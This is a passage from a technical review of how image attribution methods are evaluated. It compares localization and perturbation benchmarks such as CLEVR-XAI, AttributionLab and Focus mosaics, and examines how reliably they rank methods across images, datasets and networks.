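| Grad-CAM | 0.15 / 0.22 | 0.16 / 0.23 | 0.27 / 0.34 | 0.34 / 0.42 |
| Average share of the image | 5% | 6% | 12% | 16% |
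| Rank correlation with Unique | – | 1.00 / 0.97 | 0.98 / 0.92 | 0.95 / 0.83 |

At least for this network, the order of methods therefore depends little on which objects the mask includes, and more on the size of the target. When Arras and colleagues kept only simple questions whose target covers more than 1,000 pixels, the plain gradient's mass accuracy rose from 0.49 to 0.82, overtaking guided backpropagation's, which rose from 0.58 to 0.76. The order of methods on these questions has a correlation of 0.78 with the order on all simple questions, compared with 0.95 between the orders under the single-object and all-objects masks.

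The settings may matter as much as the masks. Arras and colleagues chose each method's settings on the single-object mask, using the same questions on which they reported results. With at most 100 noisy copies and the noise levels its inventors recommend, SmoothGrad would have scored at least 0.10 lower in mass accuracy, about level with the plain gradient. The version of LRP that led follows only positive contributions through the hidden layers. Rao and colleagues warned that this kind of method can localize well by leaving out part of the computation. LRP-ε, applied to every layer, did very poorly.

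### Whether the network used the marked object

All these scores assume that a network uses the marked objects when it answers correctly. This assumption is safest for questions about colour, because colours are random and a network that names them reliably must use at least some pixels of the right object.

Arras and colleagues therefore repeated the test on colour questions alone. LRP's mass accuracy went from 0.85 to 0.87, excitation backprop's from 0.80 to 0.82 and Integrated Gradients' from 0.71 to 0.70. They conclude that the network focuses on the target whichever attribute the question concerns. The similar scores support this, but the check is partly circular because it relies on the attribution methods that the masks are meant for evaluating. It also can't show how much of the object the network needs. A few pixels are enough to tell the object's colour, and a map that highlighted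 only those pixels would get a low rank accuracy.

An object's surroundings can also be relevant. Its shadow can reveal its shape, but the masks leave shadows out, a limitation that Arras and colleagues acknowledge. The network may also need information from other objects to identify the one the question refers to.

The maps for wrong answers are some evidence that attribution reflects what the network used. In one scene, the network answered that a yellow ball was brown. All eleven maps put essentially no attribution on the ball, and Arras and colleagues suggest that the network had used a brown cylinder instead. They exclude incorrect answers from the scores because of cases like this.

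A more direct check would be to change the scene. If the network answers "metal" for a sphere, the tester can render the same scene with a rubber sphere and see whether the answer changes, then alter only the shadow or a neighbouring object. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) describes a dataset that uses interventions of this kind on artificial birds, whose class depends on particular parts, such as the beak or wings. Interventions can show which parts a trained network depends on, but not how to divide the credit when either of two parts would be enough.

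### A network that counts colours

In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) argue that controlling the images isn't enough. They trained a network to distinguish two pictures, each with one object in the centre and another near the edge, and it reached 100% accuracy. When they showed it the objects separately, it still classified the edge objects perfectly but did no better than guessing on the central ones. A mask of both objects would therefore have been wrong. The example proves that this can happen, but two training pictures are little evidence of how often it happens in CLEVR, which has about 700,000 training questions.

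Their solution is to write the network by hand. The main example receives an image with patches of four colours on a dark grey background and reports which colour has the most pixels. Its first layers recognise exact colour values. For whole numbers, the following function is 1 if *x* is greater than *i* and 0 otherwise:

$$I_{>i}(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x-i) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x-i-1)\big)$$

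Combining two such functions gives a detector for a single number *N*:

$$I_N(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(I_{>N-1}(x) - I_{>N}(x)\big)$$

For *N* = 5, an input of 5 is greater than 4 but not greater than 5, so the result is 1 − 0 = 1. An input of 6 passes both thresholds and gives 1 − 1 = 0. A colour detector adds the results for red, green and blue and subtracts 2:

$$C(r,g,b) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(I_R(r) + I_G(g) + I_B(b) - 2\big)$$

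The output is 1 only if all three values match. Further convolutional layers add up the matching pixels, and softmax turns the four totals into probabilities.

Every coloured pixel counts equally. A pixel of the winning colour raises that colour's probability, a pixel of another colour lowers it, and a background pixel has no effect. The task therefore has three correct masks, one for positive contributions, one for negative contributions and an overall mask that combines them.

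### Eight methods on the designed masks

*AttributionLab* scores each map by precision and recall. With *a_j* for the attribution of pixel *j*, rescaled to lie between −1 and 1, and *g_j* for its value in the mask, they are

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\sum_j |a_j g_j|}{\sum_j |a_j|} \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{\sum_j |a_j g_j|}{\sum_j |g_j|}$$

and the final score is $F_1 = 2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall} / (\text{precision} + \text{recall})$. Precision is the energy score with absolute values. Recall also requires the map to cover the whole target evenly. If a mask has 100 pixels and a map gives 1 to one of them, 0.1 to the other 99 and nothing elsewhere, its precision is 1 but its recall is 0.11, so *F*₁ is only 0.20. This would be unfair on a photograph, where the network may use part of an object, but it is reasonable here because every marked pixel matters equally.

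A method fails the test if *F*₁ is below 0.5, and the result can depend on the mask. DeepSHAP, which propagates differences from a baseline image back through the network, passes with the overall mask. It fails with the positive or the negative mask alone because it finds the right pixels but often gives them the wrong sign.

The threshold is also rather lenient for coarse maps. About half the pixels in each patch are background, so a map that fills the winning patch evenly has a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an *F*₁ of 0.67 on the positive mask.

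Zhang, Li and colleagues then compare the ranking by *F*₁ on the positive mask with rankings from three tests that change pixels. Insertion and deletion work as in the brain tumour study. Sensitivity-N blacks out *N* random pixels at a time and measures how well the change in output correlates with their total attribution. In the table, 1 is the best rank. IBA (information bottleneck attribution) adds noise inside the network to find which information the prediction needs.

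| Method | *F*₁ | Insertion | Deletion | Sensitivity-N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 1 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| IBA | 2 | 7 | 8 | 7 |
| Guided backpropagation | 3 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Extremal perturbations | 4 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| DeepSHAP | 5 | 8 | 2 | 6 |
| Occlusion | 6 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Integrated Gradients | 7 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Grad-CAM | 8 | 4 | 6 | 3 |
| Printed rank correlation with *F*₁ | – | 0.02 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
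| Correlation recalculated from these ranks | – | −0.36 | −0.19 | 0.02 |

The paper's correlations don't match its ranks, and it doesn't explain why. For insertion, the squared rank differences add up to 114, so Spearman's formula gives 1 − 684/504, or −0.36. With eight methods, a correlation has to reach about 0.74 to be significant at the 5% level, so neither the reported nor the recalculated correlations show reliable agreement.

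The disagreement is partly deliberate. The background colour is (20, 20, 20), but the three tests replace pixels with black, a colour the network wasn't built to handle. Any unknown colour activates extra channels with random connections to the counting layers, so blacking out an irrelevant pixel can change the answer. This imitates the unpredictable behaviour of a trained network on unfamiliar images.

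In a version without these channels, the printed correlations rise to 0.42, 0.61 and 0.81, while those calculated from the ranks in the corresponding table are 0.76, 0.67 and 0.43. Zhang, Li and colleagues attribute the improvement to removing the unseen colours. But according to the table captions, the mask also changes from the positive one to the overall one, so the comparison can't show how much of the improvement comes from the network and how much from the mask. IBA drops from second to last on *F*₁, probably because it gives no negative values and so can't represent the losing colours. The *F*₁ rankings in the two versions have a correlation of −0.10.

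Another designed network counts white pixels and outputs the remainder after division by 30. Insertion, deletion and Sensitivity-N agree almost perfectly with *F*₁ on this task, with correlations of 0.94, 0.98 and 1.00. However, Zhang, Li and colleagues had to adapt the tests for it, so that insertion and deletion credit a step when the changed pixel is white. The white pixels are also the correct mask, so the high correlations were close to guaranteed.

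### From designed images to photographs

Hand-set weights remove the doubt about which pixels the network uses, but they also make the network less like a trained one. For example, the number detector's output rises in a straight line from 0 at *N* − 1 to 1 at *N*, then falls back to 0 at *N* + 1. The slope changes from +1 to −1 at *N*, so the gradient there depends on how the software handles the corner. A trained network is unlikely to respond so abruptly to a change of one unit in colour, so a gradient method's trouble with this detector may not matter elsewhere.

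As with DiFull, failing *AttributionLab*'s tests is more informative than passing them. *AttributionLab* finds two problems that are likely to extend beyond its synthetic tasks. Integrated Gradients fails with a black baseline but passes with the true background colour, and CLEVR-XAI found a similar sensitivity in a trained network. LIME's result depends on the software that divides the image into patches. Zhang, Li and colleagues show that changing the baseline or the patches also changes the maps for ImageNet photographs, but they give only example pictures, not localization scores.

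CLEVR-XAI can be roughly compared with photographs because Fong and colleagues tested five of the same methods on photographs: the gradient, deconvolution, guided backpropagation, excitation backprop and Grad-CAM. The correlation between CLEVR-XAI's single-object mass accuracy and their pointing game scores is 0 in three of the four combinations of network and dataset, and −0.10 in the fourth. Nearly all of this disagreement comes from Grad-CAM, which ranks first of the five on every set of photographs and last on CLEVR-XAI. Without it, the correlation is 1 in three combinations and 0.8 in the fourth. Four methods are very few, and the scoring rules differ, but the result suggests that some of the ranking carries over between CLEVR-XAI and photographs.

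The design of the task may help explain Grad-CAM's reversal. The queried object covers under 3% of a CLEVR-XAI image on average, compared with 18% for the masks that Nishankar and colleagues used on photographs. On CLEVR-XAI's largest targets, Grad-CAM's rank accuracy rises from 0.17 to 0.55, level with the plain gradient. Its mass accuracy is still the lowest, at 0.29, so object size doesn't fully explain the reversal. The CLEVR-XAI result is a good reason not to rely on Grad-CAM for small objects in crowded scenes, but it doesn't justify rejecting the method for ordinary photographs.

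The CLEVR-XAI and AttributionLab scores are now historical, since neither covers transformers, and recent work hasn't settled how well such results carry over. *XAI-Units* (2025) also pairs synthetic data with handcrafted models, and its stated goal is to provide a controlled environment rather than replicate real-world conditions. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* returns to training a network, using geometric shapes placed over busy pictures from the *Where's Waldo?* books. Because the backgrounds vary, it is reasonable to assume the network uses the shape, though it might still recognise a square by one corner. Nishankar and colleagues measure how rankings transfer between network designs, but only on photographs.

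Designed masks and tests that change the input have also conflicted on time series. *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?* (2025) used eight synthetic two-class datasets. Measured against the known relevant intervals, attributions scored better for class 1 on seven datasets, but under the perturbation test they scored better for class 0 on six. The known intervals come from the data, so the study can't fully distinguish a faulty perturbation test from a network that used something other than those intervals.

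## How repeatable the rankings are across images, datasets and models

If a localization test ranks attribution methods differently each time someone runs it, its ranking can't predict the ranking from another test. Researchers have measured how well rankings repeat across images, datasets and networks, but more often for perturbation tests, which change pixels and record the network's response, than for localization tests.

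### The attenuation bound

In psychological testing, the repeatability of a test is called its reliability. Suppose each method's score is a true value *T* plus a random error *E*. Reliability is the share of the variation between scores that comes from true differences between the methods:

$$r = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(T)}{\mathrm{Var}(T) + \mathrm{Var}(E)}$$

This is also the correlation one would expect between two runs of the same test. Random error weakens the correlation between different tests too. If the errors of tests A and B are independent, then

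$$\rho_{\text{observed}} = \rho_{\text{true}}\sqrt{r_A\, r_B} \quad\text{and so}\quad |\rho_{\text{observed}}| \le \sqrt{r_A\, r_B}$$

With reliabilities of 0.5 and 0.8, the observed correlation can't be expected to exceed √(0.5 × 0.8), or about 0.63, even if the true rankings are identical. This formula is exact for ordinary correlations and a good approximation for rank correlations.

Averaging over more images raises the reliability. If a single image gives reliability *r*, the average over *m* images gives

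$$r_m = \frac{m\,r}{1 + (m-1)\,r}$$

A ranking with a reliability of 0.2 on one photograph has a reliability of 0.71 on 10 photographs and 0.996 on 1,000. Differences between photographs therefore barely limit the correlation between two tests that each use hundreds of them. But adding photographs doesn't remove an error that affects all of them, such as one caused by a peculiarity of one network or dataset.

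The bound also assumes independent errors. Two tests that score the same maps from the same network share some errors, so their observed correlation can exceed the bound.

### Mosaics with two images of the target class

*Focus! Rating XAI Methods and Finding Biases* (Arias-Duart, Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues, 2021) introduced Focus, a localization test that later work on reliability builds on. The test uses a 2 × 2 mosaic with two photographs of the target class and two of other classes. The score is the share of positive attribution that falls on the two target photographs. A uniform map scores 0.5, compared with 0.25 in GridPG on a 2 × 2 grid.

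Arias-Duart and colleagues compared six methods on three convolutional networks and four datasets. They found LRP and Grad-CAM consistently reliable, while SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients produced maps that didn't depend on the class.

To check whether the arrangement of the photographs matters, they also scored Grad-CAM on 2,812 mosaics for each of the six possible arrangements, using a VGG16 trained to distinguish dogs from cats. Scores tended to be higher when the two target photographs were next to each other than when they were diagonal. Grad-CAM's coarse map probably explains some of this, because attribution that spills over the border between adjacent target photographs still counts as correct, while in a diagonal arrangement each target borders only non-target photographs. The main experiments place the photographs at random, which averages out the effect but adds variation between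 mosaics.

### Consistency from mosaic to mosaic

Fresz, Loercher and Huber (2024), in *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations*, measured how consistently such mosaics rank methods. They treated each mosaic as a judge who ranks the methods, and calculated the judges' agreement with Krippendorff's α:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Here *D_o* measures how much the mosaics' rankings differ, and *D_e* how much random rankings would differ. The value of α is 1 if every mosaic gives the same ranking and about 0 if the rankings are random. For rankings without ties, α over many mosaics nearly equals the Spearman correlation between two mosaics' rankings, averaged over all pairs.

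Fresz and colleagues tested eight attribution methods on ResNet50 and VGG11. One method, the built-in explanation of B-cos networks, needs its own version of each network, so its scores reflect both the method and the different network. The study used three sets of mosaics. Cars/Cats has 200 mosaics combining two classes that are easy to tell apart, and Mountain Dogs has 200 combining two similar breeds, the Bernese and the Greater Swiss mountain dog. The third set has 10,000 mosaics covering all 1,000 ImageNet classes.

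They extended Focus to include negative attribution. Positive attribution is a true positive (*tp*) on the target photographs and a false positive (*fp*) on the others. Negative attribution is a false negative (*fn*) on the target photographs and a true negative (*tn*) on the others. This gives seven metrics, including precision, which is the original Focus score. Only five can rank methods differently, because the false-negative rate is 1 minus sensitivity and the false-positive rate is 1 minus specificity.

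Only B-cos, Integrated Gradients, LRP and SHAP produce negative values. The table gives their α, first on ResNet50 and then on VGG11. The second column gives a newly calculated score for a map with the same positive value at every pixel.

| Metric | Constant positive map | Cars/Cats | Mountain Dogs | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision, *tp*/(*tp* + *fp*) | 0.50 | 0.81 / 0.56 | 0.24 / 0.15 | 0.61 / 0.52 |
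| Sensitivity, *tp*/(*tp* + *fn*) | 1.00 | 0.89 / 0.59 | 0.98 / 0.72 | 0.85 / 0.58 |
| Specificity, *tn*/(*tn* + *fp*) | 0.00 | 0.82 / 0.79 | 0.96 / 0.67 | 0.49 / 0.67 |
| Accuracy, (*tp* + *tn*)/all | 0.50 | 0.83 / 0.64 | 0.35 / 0.14 | 0.69 / 0.62 |
| *F*₁, from precision and sensitivity | 0.67 | 0.85 / 0.56 | 0.67 / 0.52 | 0.74 / 0.57 |

For precision, Fresz and colleagues could include all eight methods. On ResNet50, α was 0.88 on Cars/Cats, 0.25 on Mountain Dogs and 0.71 on ImageNet. On VGG11, it was 0.56, 0.14 and 0.56 on the same datasets. The values may be lower on VGG11 partly because its top prediction was the target class on 35% of the ImageNet mosaics, compared with 63% for ResNet50.

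With 10,000 mosaics, even the lowest ImageNet value, 0.49, is enough for the average ranking to be almost perfectly repeatable on new mosaics of the same kind. The ranking didn't carry over from one network to the other, though. LIME had the highest mean precision on ResNet50 but only the fifth highest on VGG11.

Fresz and colleagues also correlated the methods' scores across mosaics to see whether some mosaics are difficult for every method. On Cars/Cats with ResNet50, most correlations were close to 0 and the highest was 0.54. These low correlations are compatible with the ranking of methods, because one method can beat another on nearly every mosaic even if the two score worst on different ones.

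### Consistent rankings of the wrong property

Fresz and colleagues conclude that the added metrics are more reliable overall than precision. Specificity on ImageNet with ResNet50 is an exception, scoring 0.49 compared with 0.61 for precision. The Mountain Dogs results are a more serious problem for their conclusion.

The networks can hardly tell the two breeds apart, so there should be little class-specific localization to rank. As expected, α is low for precision and accuracy on this pair, but on ResNet50 it reaches 0.98 for sensitivity and 0.96 for specificity.

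Sensitivity is computed only from the target photographs and specificity only from the others, so both depend heavily on how much of a map is positive. B-cos maps contain very few negative values, and Fresz and colleagues report that they consistently score near 0 on specificity. A method with mostly positive maps will rank high on sensitivity and low on specificity for almost every mosaic, whether or not it finds the right photographs. This stable difference in sign probably explains the high α values. Precision and accuracy are therefore the better localization tests of the five, although they are often less consistent.

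### Dummy maps

The constant positive map in the table is a dummy map, which contains no information about what the network used. It gets a perfect sensitivity score on every mosaic, exposing a fault in that score that α can't detect. Dummy maps are useful because their correct score is known in advance, unlike that of a real attribution method.

Stassin, Englebert and colleagues (2023), in *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods for Computer Vision*, checked 14 metrics using three dummy maps: random noise, the output of a Sobel filter, which marks edges, and a smooth bright spot in the centre of the image. They ranked these maps alongside nine real attribution methods on 2,000 ImageNet photographs and 2,000 CIFAR-10 images. The metrics measure faithfulness by changing pixels, robustness to small changes in the input, the complexity of the map, or its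 response to randomizing the network or the class, and none of them tests localization.

No faithfulness metric consistently put all three dummy maps near the bottom. On ResNet-50, Pixel Flipping, a deletion test, ranked random noise well, probably because blacking out scattered pixels disrupts a network wherever the pixels are. Another metric checks whether the class probability rises as pixels are added from least to most important, and it ranked the central-spot map best or worst depending on the dataset.

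A high rank for a dummy map can be correct. The central spot never changes, so it should rank first in a test of robustness, and it did on two of the three robustness metrics. On the third, the Local Lipschitz Estimate, the edge filter ranked among the best methods, although edges change when the image does.

Stassin and colleagues also looked for redundant metrics. They used Kendall's τ, which is the share of method pairs that two metrics rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. Two complexity metrics had a τ between 0.94 and 1.00, but both measure how concentrated a map is, so their agreement provides little independent confirmation. No two faithfulness metrics correlated significantly on every combination of network and dataset.

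The same three dummy maps would be useful in localization tests, where each would check something different. The expected energy scores follow from how the tests work:

| Dummy map | Box or mask on an ordinary photograph | 2 × 2 GridPG |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | the target's share of the image area | 25% |
| Central spot | above the area share if objects tend to be central | 25% |
| Edge filter | above the area share if objects have more edges than the background | 25%, averaged over the four classes |

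On photographs, the highest-scoring dummy map is a better baseline than the area share. Zhang and colleagues' centre point is already used as such a baseline in the pointing game. An edge filter would be a stricter baseline for fine-grained maps, because these maps can follow an object's outline without depending on the network's decision.

### From one dataset to another

*Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues, 2022) tested 14 attribution methods on 256 correctly classified images from each of eight datasets. All but one of its metrics are perturbation or robustness tests.

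The localization test is Impact Coverage. The tester adds an adversarial patch, a small pattern designed to make the network change its prediction, and then checks whether the map highlights the patch. If the patch covers *k* pixels, the score is the overlap (IoU) between the patch and the map's *k* highest pixels. Because the two regions are the same size, the score depends only on the share *s* of those pixels that fall inside the patch:

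$$\text{IoU} = \frac{s}{2-s}$$

That share is relevance rank accuracy with the patch as the mask, so the two scores rank methods the same way on any single image. The patch is also a better-justified target than an object's outline, because adding the patch changed the prediction.

Gevaert and colleagues found that Impact Coverage, the only localization test in their study, had the highest Krippendorff's α of all their metrics. They could run it on only three datasets, ImageNet, Caltech-256 and Places-365, because the images in the others are too small for an effective patch. Grad-CAM and KernelSHAP clearly led on all three, although the network design was ResNet18 each time. Having two methods far ahead of the rest can also raise α even if the order of the other twelve is unstable.

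The perturbation tests were less stable. DeepSHAP, an extension of DeepLIFT that needs more computation, beat DeepLIFT on 60–80% of ImageNet images under most metrics. The difference was much smaller on CIFAR-10, and on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, DeepLIFT did better on most images under almost all metrics. Gevaert and colleagues attribute this to the dataset, but they also used a different network for each one: a ResNet18 for ImageNet, a ResNet20 for CIFAR-10 and a small network with two convolutional layers for MNIST.

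They also report low correlations between most metrics, including Impact Coverage, and take this as evidence that the metrics measure different properties. However, they calculated each correlation across images for one method and then averaged over methods. A low value means that the images a method does well on under one metric are often not the ones it does well on under the other, but the metrics could still rank the methods the same way.

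The attenuation bound matters a great deal for these correlations because each score comes from a single image. Sensitivity-N, for example, removes random sets of pixels, so its score changes between runs on the same image. Gevaert and colleagues repeated it 100 times on 256 images and found that this noise made up a much larger share of the variation in scores than it did in their own version, which removes whole segments. Some of the low correlations may therefore come from noisy scores.

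Agreement across images can differ considerably from agreement between rankings. When Gevaert and colleagues changed what replaces a removed pixel in the deletion test, the scores on ImageNet still had correlations of 0.75 to 0.87 across images. When Stassin and colleagues made a similar change to Pixel Flipping, the rank correlation τ between the resulting orderings of methods could fall below 0.2. The experiments used different methods and replacement values, but the contrast is a good reason not to treat one kind of correlation as evidence for the other.

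### From one network to another

Duan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations*, compared rankings of eight methods across six convolutional networks and four datasets. Their benchmark, Meta-Rank, uses only perturbation tests, one removing the most important pixels first and the other the least important. They did not test every network on every dataset, so there are 26 combinations of network, dataset and test rather than 48.

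They calculated rank correlations for three of the networks on three of the datasets and called a correlation strong if it was above 0.8:

| What changed between the two rankings | Strong correlations |
|---|---|
| Network | 2 of 18 |
| Dataset | 5 of 18 |
| Order of removal | 0 of 9 |

The only two strong correlations between networks were between ResNet-18 and Inception-v4 on Food-101, a dataset of food photographs. When the most important pixels were removed first on ImageNet, LRP was the worst method on Inception-v4 but did much better on ResNet-18 and VGG-19.

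The threshold of 0.8 is strict, because with eight methods a correlation of about 0.74 is already significant at the 5% level. Rankings below the threshold may therefore still be related, and Duan and colleagues classify some of them as moderately correlated.

Rankings were much more stable within one training run. Duan and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on satellite images and ranked the methods after 50, 100, 150 and 200 passes through the data. The final ranking had one difference from those at 100 and 150, and two from the one at 50. If one difference means two neighbouring methods swapped places, the final ranking's correlation with those at 100 and 150 is 0.98. The supplement to *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations* reports similar stability for an Inception-v4 on the same images and a ResNet-18 on Food-101.

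This stability is more useful as a check on the measurement than as a finding about training, because a network changes little late in training and comparing its later versions is almost like running the same test twice. The stable results suggest that random error isn't the main reason rankings diverge between networks. Duan and colleagues didn't compare separate training runs of the same network, which would show how much of the divergence comes from the networks' design and how much from chance in training.

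Meta-Rank combines the 26 rankings into one leaderboard. If method *p* beats method *q* in a share *P* of the cases, the difference between their scores should be

$$\kappa_p - \kappa_q = \log\frac{P}{1-P}$$

Input×Gradient comes first with 2.32, followed by Integrated Gradients with 2.07. That difference corresponds to Input×Gradient winning about 56% of the cases, or 15 out of 26, so the leaderboard is a poor guide to which of the two would do better on a particular network. It is an even poorer guide to localization, since Input×Gradient was near chance on GridPG when Rao and colleagues applied it to the input image.

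Nishankar and colleagues found a mean correlation of 0.35 between networks on the box test. If we treat this as the reliability of a ranking across networks, and assume a second test is no more stable, the upper bound on the correlation between the two tests is √(0.35 × 0.35), or 0.35. Someone who runs a box test on one network and a mask test on another should therefore not expect a correlation much above 0.35, even if the two tests agree closely in principle. Their correlation of 0.71 between box and mask tests doesn't contradict this, because both tests scored maps from the same network.
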